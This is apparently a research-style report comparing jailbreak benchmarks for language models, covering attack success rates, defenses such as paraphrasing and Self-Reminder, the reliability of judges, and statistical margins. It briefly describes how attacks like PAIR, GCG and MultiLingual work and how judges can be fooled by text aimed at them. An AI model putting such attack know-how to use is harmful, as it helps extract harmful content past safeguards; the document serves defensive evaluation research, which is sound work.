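Nine attacks appear in all three grids: GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, Cipher, DeepInception, ICA, PAIR, ReNeLLM and TAP. On these attacks alone, paraphrasing is no longer first in PandaBench, averaging 4.7%, behind Goal Prioritization at 3.9% and Self-Reminder at 4.0%. In AISafetyLab it remains fifth of the six shared defenses, at 40%, and in TeleAI-Safety it ties with the perplexity filter for last, at 23%.

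Paraphrasing reduced the ASR of these nine attacks by a similar proportion in two of the grids, about 53% in PandaBench and 51% in TeleAI-Safety, compared with 40% in AISafetyLab. It ranks lower in TeleAI-Safety largely because defenses such as in-context defense did much better there than in PandaBench.

Vicuna's weakness doesn't obviously explain the rest of the disagreement. On Qwen3-1.7B, the most vulnerable model in PandaBench, paraphrasing still had a lower ASR than Goal Prioritization (13% versus 23%). Vicuna may differ from Qwen3-1.7B in some other way that matters, but the grids share no model that would settle this.

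The choice of judge may also affect the results. A rewritten request can lose detail, so the answer may be too vague for GPT-4o to score it 10 but still harmful enough for Llama Guard 3 to flag.

The defense's code may also affect the results. In PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.paraphrase*, the defense uses an assistant model to paraphrase the latest message, with a default limit of 512 tokens. In PandaBench the assistant is Llama-3.1-8B, which has its own safety training. If it refuses to paraphrase a harmful request, the target model receives the refusal instead of the request, and the attack fails without any paraphrasing.

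When a paraphrase runs over several lines, the code also deletes the first line and keeps the rest, but it prints a warning that it removes everything after the first line. Deleting the first line helps if that line is only an introduction such as "Here is a paraphrase." If it contains the request itself, the defense has discarded the request, and the low ASR is misleading. It is unclear how often either case occurred in the PandaBench experiments.

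These data can't show how much each difference contributes. Recalculating the averages for nine attacks removes one difference, but any two of the grids still differ in several others at once, among target models, requests, judges and code. The judge could therefore explain the scores as well as the code could. Separating these effects would require, for example, running PandaGuard's paraphrasing code on Vicuna with the AISafetyLab requests, attacks and judge, then changing one part at a time.

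### What 50 or 100 requests can show

Even if two teams used identical software, they would get somewhat different scores from different samples of harmful requests. For an ASR of *p* measured on *n* independent requests, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 50 requests and an ASR of 50%, the standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 50, or 7.1 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 14 points either way. Using 100 requests would reduce the margin to about 10 points, and using 200 would reduce it to about 7.

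| Requests | Margin at an ASR of 50% | Margin at an ASR of 10% | Highest plausible ASR after no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 points | ±8.3 points | 5.8% |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points | 3.0% |
| 342 | ±5.3 points | ±3.2 points | 0.9% |

The last column applies to results such as Prompt Guard's. If an attack fails on all 50 requests, its true success rate on similar requests could still be almost 6%.

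In AISafetyLab, PAIR succeeded on 15 of 50 requests (30%) against SafeDecoding and 12 of 50 (24%) against Aligner. The margins of error run from 17% to 43% and from 12% to 36%, so they mostly overlap. Comparing the defenses request by request would be more precise, because both faced the same 50. The strongest evidence for Aligner would be if it stopped three attacks that SafeDecoding missed and the two agreed on the other 47 requests. But two equally good defenses that disagreed on three requests would split them 3–0 one way or the other a quarter of the time. If the defenses disagreed on more requests, the same difference of three would be weaker evidence.

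Averages over many attacks are more reliable, but the answers behind them aren't independent, because a request that gets past a defense under one attack is probably more likely to do so under another. Goal Prioritization's 10.2% comes from 13 attacks on 50 requests, or 650 answers. If these were independent, the standard error would be 1.2 points. If every attack succeeded on the same requests, the 650 answers would carry only as much information as 50, and the standard error would be 4.3 points. The true standard error is somewhere in between. Goal Prioritization, RA-LLM and Self-Evaluation are less than 3 points apart, so their order could easily change with new requests. The 33-point gap between Goal Prioritization and SmoothLLM is far too large for new requests to reverse.

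The same applies to PandaBench. Testing 49 models makes its averages for those models much steadier, but it still covers only 100 different requests.

The top-ranked defense was probably also lucky, because several of the 29 may be about equally good and the one with the most favorable errors comes first. Its score will tend to get worse when someone repeats the test. The margins above account only for the choice of requests. Using a different list of attacks moved the perplexity filter's average from 2% to 72.5%, and testing more requests would not correct that.

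### From Vicuna to the models of 2026

Vicuna-7B dates from 2023, and defenses have much less room to differ on a better-protected model. In PandaBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average ASR of 0.3% without a defense, about six successes in 1,900 attempts, and 0.5% with one. The average rounded to 0% for eight of the nine defenses and 2% for the other, RPO, so these attacks and requests can't show which defense would help that model most. But on Qwen3-1.7B, the averages ranged from 10% with Self-Defense to 37% with the perplexity filter.

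None of the three grids includes a model released in 2026. The closest evidence is Chen and colleagues' result for GPT-5, a 2025 model, which had an average ASR of 28% compared with Vicuna's 51%, though on a slightly different list of attacks. They didn't test GPT-5 with any of the 29 defenses. They also believe that the companies' own moderation filters blocked some of the attacks on closed models. If a customer adds another filter to such a model, it may mostly catch requests that the company would have blocked anyway, so it could help much less than it does on Vicuna.

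How well a Vicuna result applies to other models probably depends on the type of defense. A perplexity filter or Prompt Guard reads the request without using the target model, so it should make the same decision about a given prompt whichever model it protects. But an attacker facing a stronger model will use different prompts. Self-Reminder, Goal Prioritization and Self-Evaluation depend on the model's ability to follow instructions or recognize harm, and may work better on a more capable model. Results for Safety-Tuning or Safe Unlearning are the least transferable, because they show what about 1,000 training examples did for a model with little safety training, and current models have usually had far more of it.

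Newer models aren't always harder to jailbreak, however. In PandaBench, the undefended ASR was 17% for Qwen2.5-7B and 25% for the newer Qwen3-8B. Someone running a small open model with little safety training may therefore still be able to use the Vicuna grids to choose which defenses to try. They would need to test those defenses on their own model, since paraphrasing and Goal Prioritization ranked in a different order even on Qwen3-1.7B.

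## How far the choice of judge changes the scores

The AISafetyLab, PandaBench and TeleAI-Safety grids differ in too many ways to show how much of their disagreement comes from the judge. A cleaner test is to have several judges score the same saved answers. The attack, the requests and the target model are then identical, so any difference between the scores comes from the judge. In the widest test of this kind, Chen and colleagues scored the answers of undefended Vicuna-7B with 19 judges. GCG's attack success rate (ASR) was 0% according to one judge and 95% according to another.

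### How the three kinds of judge work and fail

The rule-based judge that Shen and colleagues built into PandaGuard has a list of 30 phrases, including "I'm sorry," "I cannot" and "As an." It counts an attack as failed if the answer begins with one of these phrases, and as successful otherwise. This is fast and costs almost nothing, but it can go wrong in both directions. If the bakery's chatbot replies, "That recipe is a family secret," the judge records a jailbreak because the reply doesn't begin with a listed phrase. If the chatbot replies, "As an experienced baker, I start with the flour," and then gives the whole recipe, the judge records a refusal.

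A classifier judge learns from labeled answers, so it can recognize an unusual refusal if its training examples included something similar. GPTFuzzer's classifier, which TeleAI-Safety and EasyJailbreak both include, learned from about 6,160 human-labeled answers. It may do poorly on answers unlike those, such as answers in another language or in code. Llama Guard checks text against a written list of risk categories, so it may miss a harmful answer that fits none of them.

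A prompted judge receives the original request, the answer and written instructions. In PandaGuard, the judge is instructed to consider how clear, detailed and accurate the answer is. A prompted judge's verdicts depend on the wording of the instructions, the score that counts as a success and the model used as the judge. With identical instructions, GPT-4o was stricter than Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, particularly on requests for expert advice and on government decision-making.

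Researchers have often chosen judges for their low cost. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024), from Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), reviewed nearly 90 jailbreak papers from May 2023 to April 2024. Phrase matching was the second most common judging method, at 23.1%, and human labeling had fallen to third. People are usually the most reliable judges, but one team in the review paid annotators $27.50 an hour, which becomes expensive for a grid with hundreds of thousands of answers.

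### Comparing judges with human labels

Zhou and colleagues tested five judges on 400 human-labeled answers. Their percentages imply that 196 of the answers were jailbreaks and 204 were not, a true ASR of 49%. The last column of the table shows the ASR that each judge would have produced, calculated from the same percentages.

| Judge | Accuracy | Jailbreaks it accepted | Failures it accepted | Time | Reported ASR |
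|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 66.75% | 74.0% | 40.2% | 1 second | 57% |
| Llama Guard | 79.75% | 64.3% | 5.4% | 3.5 minutes | 34% |
| ChatGPT with instructions | 85.5% | 85.7% | 14.7% | 3 minutes | 50% |
| GPTFuzzer classifier | 90.5% | 84.5% | 3.9% | 15 seconds | 44% |
| GPT-4-turbo with instructions | 93.5% | 94.4% | 7.4% | 12 minutes | 50% |

Phrase matching wrongly counted two of every five failed attacks as successful. Llama Guard rarely did so, but it missed more than a third of the successful attacks.

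A judge's ASR can also be accurate when many of its individual judgments are wrong. ChatGPT made 58 mistakes but came within a percentage point of the true ASR, because it wrongly accepted 30 answers as jailbreaks and wrongly rejected 28. The GPTFuzzer classifier made only 38 mistakes but understated the ASR by more than 5 points, because most of them were missed jailbreaks. ChatGPT's two kinds of mistake might not cancel out on another set of answers, so its ASR could be less accurate there.

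Ran and colleagues built a toolkit, also called JailbreakEval, that contains only judges. A user supplies a file of requests and answers, then chooses which judges to run. The toolkit reports each judge's ASR, its cost and the share of answers it managed to score. If the file contains human labels, the toolkit also reports how well each judge agreed with them.

They used it to compare 20 judges on 5,000 labeled answers from two collections, Safe-RLHF and JAILJUDGE. The table shows results for five of the judges and for a vote among five judges. "Caught" is the share of real jailbreaks that the judge correctly labeled as jailbreaks.

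| Judge | Safe-RLHF: accuracy | Safe-RLHF: caught | JAILJUDGE: accuracy | JAILJUDGE: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails classifier | 89% | 87% | 82% | 58% |
| OpenAI model with detailed instructions | 79% | 69% | 90% | 75% |
| Vote among five judges | 81% | 70% | 86% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71% | 52% | 82% | 81% |
| Phrase list from the GCG paper | 59% | 99% | 72% | 94% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 47% | 9% | 68% | 3% |

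The best judge on one collection wasn't the best on the other. The BeaverTails classifier may have had an advantage on Safe-RLHF because some of the same researchers worked on both.

The accuracy figures are also easy to misread because the share of jailbreaks differs between datasets. The results imply that about 58% of the Safe-RLHF answers were jailbreaks, compared with 31% of those from JAILJUDGE. A judge that called every Safe-RLHF answer a jailbreak would have been right 58% of the time, only a point less than the GCG phrase list. On JAILJUDGE, a judge that called no answer a jailbreak would have been right 69% of the time, slightly more than OpenAI's moderation service. That service looks for overtly harmful language, so it can miss a jailbroken answer that is politely worded.

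Combining the five judges by vote didn't solve the problem. The vote came second on both collections, but the BeaverTails classifier had a higher average and a higher minimum. Ran and colleagues suggest that the weaker judges pulled the vote's result down. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), a National University of Singapore study of combined defenses, later concluded that no judging strategy, including majority voting, clearly agrees best with people.

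### How often judges agree with one another

When there are no human labels, researchers can still measure whether two judges agree. The plain percentage of agreement can be misleading, because two judges that reject most answers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of answers on which the judges agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how many answers each accepts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

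Suppose a rule-based judge accepts 40 out of 100 answers, a prompted judge accepts 12, and both accept the same 7. They both reject 55, so they agree on 62 answers. They would agree on 57.6 by chance, because 0.40 × 0.12 + 0.60 × 0.88 = 0.576. Kappa is therefore (0.62 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576), or about 0.10.

Shen and colleagues found kappas of 0.071 to 0.126 between their rule-based judge and the three language models. Part of the disagreement comes from strictness, since PandaBench counts only a 10 out of 10 as a jailbreak, while the rule-based judge counts any answer that doesn't open with a listed phrase. In the example above, kappa would be only 0.34 even if the rule-based judge counted all 12 of the prompted judge's jailbreaks as jailbreaks too. But strictness alone can't explain a value near 0.1, so the two kinds of judge also disagreed about which answers were jailbreaks.

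The three language models agreed moderately with one another. All the judges agreed more on sexual content and harassment than on malware and economic harm, where instructions for a crime are harder to distinguish from ordinary technical or financial information.

The rule-based judge produced higher ASRs for every harm category, defense and attack. That alone wouldn't change which defense ranks first. Qwen2.5-72B poses a more serious problem for a ranking because it was stricter or more lenient than the other judges on particular defenses.

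Kappa measures agreement rather than accuracy, so two language models that make the same mistakes will have a high kappa. Shen and colleagues had no human labels to reveal such mistakes, but they plan to add human evaluation.

### Nineteen judges and one set of answers

The TeleAI-Safety experiment included 19 attacks on Vicuna-7B and also had no human labels. The table shows 11 of the 19 judges, with averages calculated from the published scores. The MultiLingual attack translates requests into less common languages.

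| Judge | Kind | Average of 19 attacks | GCG | PAIR | MultiLingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldLM | Classifier | 66% | 95% | 96% | 27% |
| GPT-4 | Prompted | 63% | 88% | 96% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Prompted | 61% | 46% | 97% | 28% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Classifier | 61% | 91% | 94% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | Prompted | 57% | 56% | 97% | 0% |
| PatternMatch | Rule-based | 53% | 93% | 84% | 25% |
| HarmBench judge | Classifier | 49% | 67% | 18% | 16% |
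| GPTFuzzer classifier | Classifier | 46% | 10% | 29% | 95% |
| PrefixMatch | Rule-based | 33% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| RADAR | Debating agents | 19% | 11% | 2% | 38% |
| ShieldGemma | Classifier | 6% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Knowing what kind of judge a test used is not enough to interpret its scores. GCG's ASR is 93% with PatternMatch and 0% with PrefixMatch, though both judges are rule-based. One probably looks for refusals and the other for an agreeing opening, as AISafetyLab's two rule-based judges do. Among the classifiers, average ASR ranges from 6% to 66%.

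The judge also changes which attack looks stronger. PAIR beats GCG 97% to 46% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but loses 18% to 67% with the HarmBench judge. MultiLingual is the most successful of all 19 attacks with the GPTFuzzer classifier, but scores no more than 38% with any other judge. This is probably because the classifier misjudges answers in languages that were rare in its training data.

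PAIR's ASR averages 74% over all 19 judges, but no single judge's score is within 9 points of that. Twelve judges gave PAIR at least 94%, and most of the others gave it far less. The average therefore depends mainly on how many high-scoring and low-scoring judges the team included.

AutoDAN was the one striking exception to the disagreement, with all 19 judges scoring it between 49% and 51%. Even ShieldGemma, which gave no other attack more than 30%, scored it in that range. The answers may have been unusually clear, but such close agreement could also mean that something went wrong when the team saved or scored them.

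Chen and colleagues present RADAR, their own judge, as a step toward an objective standard. It gave their multi-turn attack, Morpheus, an ASR of 18%, while ten of the 11 general language models gave it at least 89%. RADAR's score could be right, since the other models may all have counted answers that only looked harmful as successful attacks. The experiment shows that RADAR is stricter, but only human labels could show whether it is a better judge.

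### From judging errors to a wrong ranking

A judge's effect on the ASR depends on two error rates. The true positive rate, or TPR, is the share of real jailbreaks that the judge accepts. The false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of failed attacks that it accepts. If *p* is the true success rate, then

$$\text{observed ASR} = \mathrm{TPR} \times p + \mathrm{FPR} \times (1 - p)$$

The first term counts the successful attacks that the judge labeled correctly, and the second counts the failed attacks that it wrongly labeled as jailbreaks. Many attacks fail against a good defense, so the second term can be larger than the first. With Zhou and colleagues' error rates, two defenses that really allow 10% and 20% of attacks to succeed would score as follows.

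| Judge | True rate of 10% | True rate of 20% | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 43.6% | 47.0% | 3.4 points |
| GPT-4-turbo | 16.1% | 24.8% | 8.7 points |

Under phrase matching, for example, the first defense scores 43.6% (0.74 × 10% + 0.402 × 90%), and more than four-fifths of its apparent jailbreaks are false alarms.

Both judges still rank the better defense first. Any judge will do so if its error rates are the same for both defenses and its TPR is higher than its FPR. The observed gap between the defenses is then the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is 0.34 for phrase matching and 0.87 for GPT-4-turbo.

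But a smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. If the testers used a separate sample of requests for each defense, they would need about 160 requests per defense with GPT-4-turbo as the judge before the gap exceeded the usual 95% margin of error. They would need about 1,700 with phrase matching and about 100 with a perfect judge. A cheap judge can therefore require a much larger experiment, which may cost more than using a better judge.

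The order can change if the judge makes more mistakes on one defense than on the other, which is a real risk because many defenses alter the style of the answers. Aligner rewrites them, Self-Reminder may lead the model to add warnings, and paraphrasing the request can make the answer vaguer. A filter may also return a standard message that isn't on the judge's list of refusals. If the bakery's filter replied, "Please ask about something else in the shop," PandaGuard's rule-based judge would count every blocked attack as a success.

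Even a small difference in FPR between the two defenses could reverse the order above. If the better defense raised phrase matching's FPR from 40% to 44%, the two would appear equally good, and any further increase would put the worse one first. GPT-4-turbo's FPR would have to rise more, from about 7% to 17%, before the two appeared equal.

Error rates can differ by this much for Llama Guard 3, which judged the AISafetyLab grid. From Ran and colleagues' results, its TPR works out at 52% on Safe-RLHF and 81% on JAILJUDGE, and its FPR at about 3% and 18%. Suppose one defense lets 20% of attacks through and its answers resemble those in Safe-RLHF, while a second lets only 10% through but its answers resemble those in JAILJUDGE. The observed ASR would be 13% for the first and 24% for the second, so the better defense would appear to let through almost twice as many attacks as the worse one. This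 is a severe case, because two defenses on the same model will usually produce more similar answers than two separate collections do. But neither AISafetyLab nor the other two grids measured the judge's errors separately for each defense, so nobody knows how close they came to this case.

In principle, a tester could solve the equation for *p* and correct the score:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

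But this correction works only with error rates measured on the same kind of answers. Goal Prioritization's average of 10.2% in AISafetyLab becomes about 15% with the Safe-RLHF error rates and an impossible −12% with the JAILJUDGE rates. To correct a score, a tester would have to label a sample of answers from each defense by hand.

Repeated attempts also make false positives more likely. Luo and Han count a request as jailbroken if any of a fixed number of attempts succeeds, and they allow up to 80. If its mistakes were independent, a judge with GPT-4-turbo's FPR of 7.35% would wrongly accept at least one of five failed attempts about 32% of the time, and at least one of 80 almost every time.

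In practice, either the judge's mistakes are evidently not independent or its FPR is much lower on clear refusals. When Luo and Han sent plain harmful requests to GPT-4o and scored the answers with the HarmBench judge, the ASR rose only from 7% with five attempts to 11% with 80. Most of the answers were probably refusals that any competent judge would recognize. Attacks that produce long, ambiguous answers would give the judge many more chances to make a mistake.

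### Judges that check whether the answer is useful

Much of the recent work on judges deals with answers that neither refuse nor help the attacker, such as the fiction and repetitions that counted as successes in AISafetyLab. The judge in that test, Llama Guard 3, is designed to classify answers as safe or unsafe, not to check whether they would be of any use.

StrongREJECT, from 2024, is the best-known Western attempt to solve this. It has its own set of forbidden questions and originally used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The judge first checks whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is. The "empty jailbreaks" in the title of its paper, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, are attacks that get the model to respond without producing anything useful.

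JAILJUDGE, also from 2024, combines a set of human-labeled answers with a judge made up of several cooperating agents that explain their verdicts. The set covers a wide range of attack scenarios, so Ran and colleagues used it to test other judges.

GuidedBench (2025) gives the judge a guideline for each question, written by hand. For the ginger biscuits, a guideline might list the ingredients, quantities and oven temperature. The judge then has a concrete list to check and less room for its own opinion. But someone has to write a guideline for every new question, and JailMeter (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed guideline can be too restrictive when a question has many possible answers.

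Huang and colleagues work mainly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with coauthors at Renmin University and Boston University. Their judge, JailMeter, removes irrelevant material before it reaches a verdict. Five agents, all based on GPT-4o mini, divide the work:

1. The first agent splits the answer into small units of meaning, such as a warning or a single instruction.
2. The second selects the units that bear on the original request.
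3. The third scores how well the selection satisfies the request, and the fourth scores how concise it is.
4. The second agent uses these scores to revise its selection. The process repeats until the combined score stops improving or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.
5. The fifth agent reads only the final selection and decides whether it answers the request completely.

The combined score is

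$$Q = s_{\mathrm{rel}} - \beta\,(1 - s_{\mathrm{con}})$$

where *s*<sub>rel</sub> is the relevance score, *s*<sub>con</sub> is the conciseness score, and *β* sets the penalty for unnecessary text. Without the penalty, the second agent could get a high score by selecting everything. In the grandmother's story, it should find almost nothing to select, and the fifth agent would then have no recipe to accept.

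To test the method, the team wrote 60 harmful questions, ran 11 attacks on each and collected GPT-4o mini's answers. They removed answers with obvious refusals and labeled 330 of the rest. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if the model had understood the request and given a complete, clear answer. About 22% met this standard. The ASRs in the table are calculated from the published error rates.

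| Judge | Accuracy | Jailbreaks caught | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | 29.1% | 98.6% | 92% |
| Instructions from the past-tense attack's paper | 69.4% | 75.3% | 42% |
| HarmBench judge | 80.3% | 84.9% | 35% |
| StrongREJECT | 80.9% | 25.7% | 8% |
| Refusal phrases, then Llama Guard | 77.9% | 0% | 0% |
| JailMeter | 97.3% | 94.5% | 22% |
| JailMeter, small version | 95.2% | 90.4% | 23% |

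JailbreakRadar, the judge from another jailbreak benchmark, counted nearly every answer that sounded cooperative as a successful jailbreak. The combination of refusal phrases and Llama Guard counted none, yet it was right 77.9% of the time because most of the answers were failures. By accuracy, it would rank above the past-tense paper's judging instructions, even though it is useless for finding jailbreaks.

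The comparison favors JailMeter in two ways. First, the labels use JailMeter's definition of success. The HarmBench judge also counts incomplete or faulty attempts as successes, so some of its "errors" are correct by its own standard. Second, Huang and colleagues ran StrongREJECT on GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4 Turbo. The weaker model may have missed jailbreaks that GPT-4 Turbo would have caught, so StrongREJECT's 25.7% is probably a poor guide to how it performs as designed.

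JailMeter's advantage is easier to interpret when it is compared with other instructions for the same model. With GPT-4o mini, HarmBench's written instructions were 79.7% accurate. JailMeter's fifth agent alone reached 87.9%, because its instructions are to identify the intent of the request, summarize the answer and compare the two. Selecting the relevant parts once raised accuracy to 90.9%, and repeated revision raised it to 97.3%. Better instructions therefore accounted for almost half of the improvement, and they require far less computation than running five agents in a loop.

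The small version is a 7-billion-parameter model that the team trained on JailMeter's verdicts and reasoning. It reads the answer only once, so it takes much less compute. Both versions also accepted all 100 helpful answers to harmless instructions, which suggests that they can recognize a complete answer. This second test was easy, though, because every answer in it was a success.

### What stricter judging does to earlier scores

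Huang and colleagues used the small version to rescore the 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models. Several attacks had much lower ASRs than their inventors had reported. The drops tended to be largest for attacks that restate a request, break it into parts or keep rewriting it. After enough changes, the request may no longer ask for the same thing. The model then answers it willingly and a lenient judge records a success, even though the attacker doesn't get what the original request asked for.

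This may explain PAIR's scores in the TeleAI-Safety experiment. PAIR keeps rewriting the request, and its ASR was 18% with the HarmBench judge but at least 96% with GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as judges. The HarmBench judge checks whether the answer does what the original request asked. If the rewritten requests had drifted from the original, it would have rejected many answers that the other judges labeled harmful. Someone would have to read the answers to confirm this.

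The new scores reflect more than the change of judge, because Huang and colleagues also used their own questions, their own copies of the attacks and, in many cases, newer models. To find out how much of a drop came from stricter judging, they would have needed to score the answers that the attacks' inventors originally collected.

Some of the smaller models had lower ASRs than larger ones because they couldn't follow the more complicated attacks and gave answers that didn't address the request. A judge that counts any answer without a refusal as a jailbreak would make these models look less safe than a strict judge would, and could reverse the comparison with larger models.

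Another approach avoids judging harm. Huang and colleagues describe *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), in which Nikolić and colleagues trained models to refuse questions in subjects such as biology and mathematics, then checked whether an attack recovered the correct answer. A mathematical answer is either right or wrong, so judges have little room to disagree. But attacks could work differently on refusals to do mathematics than on refusals to help with a crime.

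### Judges can be misled

Language models used as judges can also be manipulated by the text they read. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested 15 ways of altering a poor answer to raise its score, and found that many worked across several tasks and models. The judge's instructions and its underlying model both strongly affected how easily it could be misled. The reasoning models they tested were not consistently harder to mislead.

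Their tasks were translation, programming and knowledge questions, so the results don't show how often this happens in jailbreak tests. Someone who wants harmful information gains nothing by fooling the judge. The risk is greater when an attack uses the judge's score to choose its prompts, which is why JailbreakBench doesn't allow this. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that both versions of JailMeter could be vulnerable to text aimed at the judge, since an answer could distort the evidence the agents select.

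## What changes when one setting is varied and the rest are held fixed

Changing one setting while holding the rest fixed can isolate causes that the attack-defense grids can't. *Bag of Tricks* (Xu, Liu and Liu, 2024) tests eight settings this way. The team, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), ran about 354 experiments, which took roughly 55,000 hours of processor time.

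### Eight settings, one at a time

Four settings concern the target model: its size, any further training, whether its standing instructions include a safety reminder, and its chat template, the fixed format that marks where the user's message begins and ends. The other four concern the attack: the assistant model that writes the prompts, the length of the string GCG appends, the amount of searching allowed, and the kind of harm the request involves. The table gives examples for seven of the eight, with GPT-4 as the judge.

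| Setting changed | Attack and target | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reminder added | PAIR on Vicuna-7B | 68% | 32% |
| Safety reminder added | AutoDAN on Mistral 7B | 90% | 82% |
| Generic template replaced by the model's own | AutoDAN on Llama 3 8B | 68% | 14% |
| Generic template replaced by the model's own | AutoDAN on Mistral 7B | 74% | 86% |
| Size, 7 to 70 billion parameters | AutoDAN on Llama 2 | 32% | 10% |
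| Size, 7 to 70 billion parameters | PAIR on Llama 2 | 8% | 14% |
| Further training, Llama 2 13B to Vicuna-13B | AutoDAN | 14% | 88% |
| Assistant, Vicuna-13B to GPT-4 | An attack that keeps rewriting the request | 8% | 30% |
| Appended string five times the usual length | GCG | 2% | 64% |
| Five times as much searching | GCG | 4% | 26% |
| Five times as much searching | PAIR | 12% | 10% |

The scores are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each test used 50 requests, so differences of a few points mean little. Across types of harm, the team found higher ASRs for economic harm and political campaigning than for privacy violations and financial advice.

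The safety reminder lowered the ASR in all ten comparisons (five models and two attacks) and brought it to 0% on both Llama models. Some earlier papers had tested models with a reminder and others had left it out, so an attack could look stronger than a rival just because it was tested without one.

Xu and colleagues draw two conclusions that their data don't fully support. They write that a model's own template makes it more robust than a generic one does, but the ASR was lower with the model's own template in only five of ten comparisons. They also conclude that robustness doesn't depend on model size. The PAIR results fit that conclusion because they show no clear pattern, but AutoDAN became less successful as size increased in all three model families.

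The effect of further training is also uncertain. The "before" figure of 14% matches the team's score for the chat version of Llama 2, which has Meta's safety training. Vicuna's developers probably started from the plain version, so the figure may have jumped to 88% because Vicuna never had safety training, not because further training removed it.

More searching helped GCG but not PAIR. A benchmark that gives every attack the same small search budget will therefore make GCG look weaker than it is. Differences in budget and string length could explain some of the spread in GCG's published scores on Llama 2 7B, which range from 2% in this study to 46% in EasyJailbreak's.

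### Six defenses on two models

The team also ran seven attacks against six defenses, using requests from AdvBench and from MaliciousInstruct, a set that covers ten malicious intentions. These averages over the seven attacks can be calculated from the published scores:

| Defense | Vicuna-13B, AdvBench | Vicuna-13B, MaliciousInstruct | Llama 2 7B, AdvBench | Llama 2 7B, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
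| None | 47% | 46% | 21% | 16% |
| Self-Reminder | 33% | 31% | 3% | 5% |
| RPO | 27% | 27% | 14% | 13% |
| SmoothLLM | 9% | 27% | 10% | 12% |
| Adversarial training | 40% | 37% | 19% | 19% |
| Unlearning | 70% | 57% | 18% | 13% |
| Safety training | 34% | 31% | 22% | 18% |

The best defense depends on the model. Self-Reminder is clearly first on Llama 2 but third or fourth on Vicuna, perhaps because a reminder works better on a model that already has strong safety training. On Vicuna, SmoothLLM is far ahead on one test set and level with RPO on the other.

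One attack, GPTFuzzer, causes most of that change. It succeeded against SmoothLLM on 4% of the AdvBench requests and 84% of the MaliciousInstruct ones. Without a defense, it succeeded on 92% and 93%, so the requests seem unlikely to explain the gap. The team may have run one of the two tests differently.

Unlearning made Vicuna much less safe. On the AdvBench requests, PAIR's success rate rose from 36% to 96% and TAP's from 32% to 96%, though neither rose much on Llama 2. The tables are a better guide here than the written summary, which contradicts them. In the summary, Xu and colleagues call Vicuna-13B more resilient than Llama 2 7B and describe two of the attacks as strong defenses.

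### When a low score means that the attack got in the way

Hong and colleagues used their PromptSecurity platform to test 11 models on the same 100 harmful requests, first in plain form, then under each attack, then with each defense in place. They accessed six of the models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, through a company's interface and downloaded the other five, which were smaller. This gave 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defense. They gave the main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, only the answers.

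Because the requests match, the ASR under attack breaks down as follows:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{attack}} = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{plain}} + I - S$$

*I* is the share of requests that the model answered safely in plain form but harmfully under attack, and *S* is the share for which the reverse happened. The table shows averages over the 16 black-box attacks, without any defense.

| Model | Plain requests | Newly harmful (*I*) | No longer harmful (*S*) | Under attack |
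|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six interface models | 10.3% | 20.4% | 4.2% | 26.5% |
| Average of five downloaded models | 36.0% | 21.2% | 20.3% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 35.9% | 5.9% | 44.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.2% | 8.7% | 38.9% | 24.8% |

Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to more than half of the plain requests, although it looks much safer than Qwen3-8B in the last column. The attacks mostly made it less likely to give a harmful answer than when it was asked directly.

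Hong and colleagues attribute much of this to task failure. In matched examples, a model answered the plain request but failed to interpret it once an attack had turned it into code, reversed text or a picture made of characters. The losses on the downloaded models were largest for attacks that disguise a request or split it up, and this pattern held when the team left out any one attack.

The difference between the two groups is smaller than it appears in the table because the interface models gave fewer harmful answers to begin with. Relative to plain requests, harmful answers fell by about 41% for the interface models and 56% for the downloaded ones. Some of this decline may be due to genuine refusals by models that recognized an attack.

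The team chose half of the 100 requests because models tend to answer them, so the plain rates don't measure how often these models answer harmful requests in general.

### Defenses that turn safe answers harmful

PromptSecurity tests defenses harder than evaluations that replay saved prompts, because its attacks that search for a prompt run against the defended model. The table covers the five downloaded models under 20 attacks, where the attack success rate (ASR) without a defense was about 38%. The last two columns cover harmless tasks. They show changes in the model's accuracy on IFEval, a standard test of following precise instructions, and in how often it refuses open-ended requests.

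| Defense | ASR | Safe answers turned harmful | Instruction following | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 2.5% | 0.6% | −32.5 points | +28.8 points |
| PrimeGuard | 6.9% | 2.4% | −9.9 | +2.3 |
| Input filter | 7.4% | 1.3% | −45.6 | +36.1 |
| Back-translation | 10.3% | 2.7% | −39.2 | +4.2 |
| JailGuard | 17.5% | 3.4% | −19.2 | +34.4 |
| SmoothLLM | 30.5% | 9.1% | −13.9 | +3.1 |
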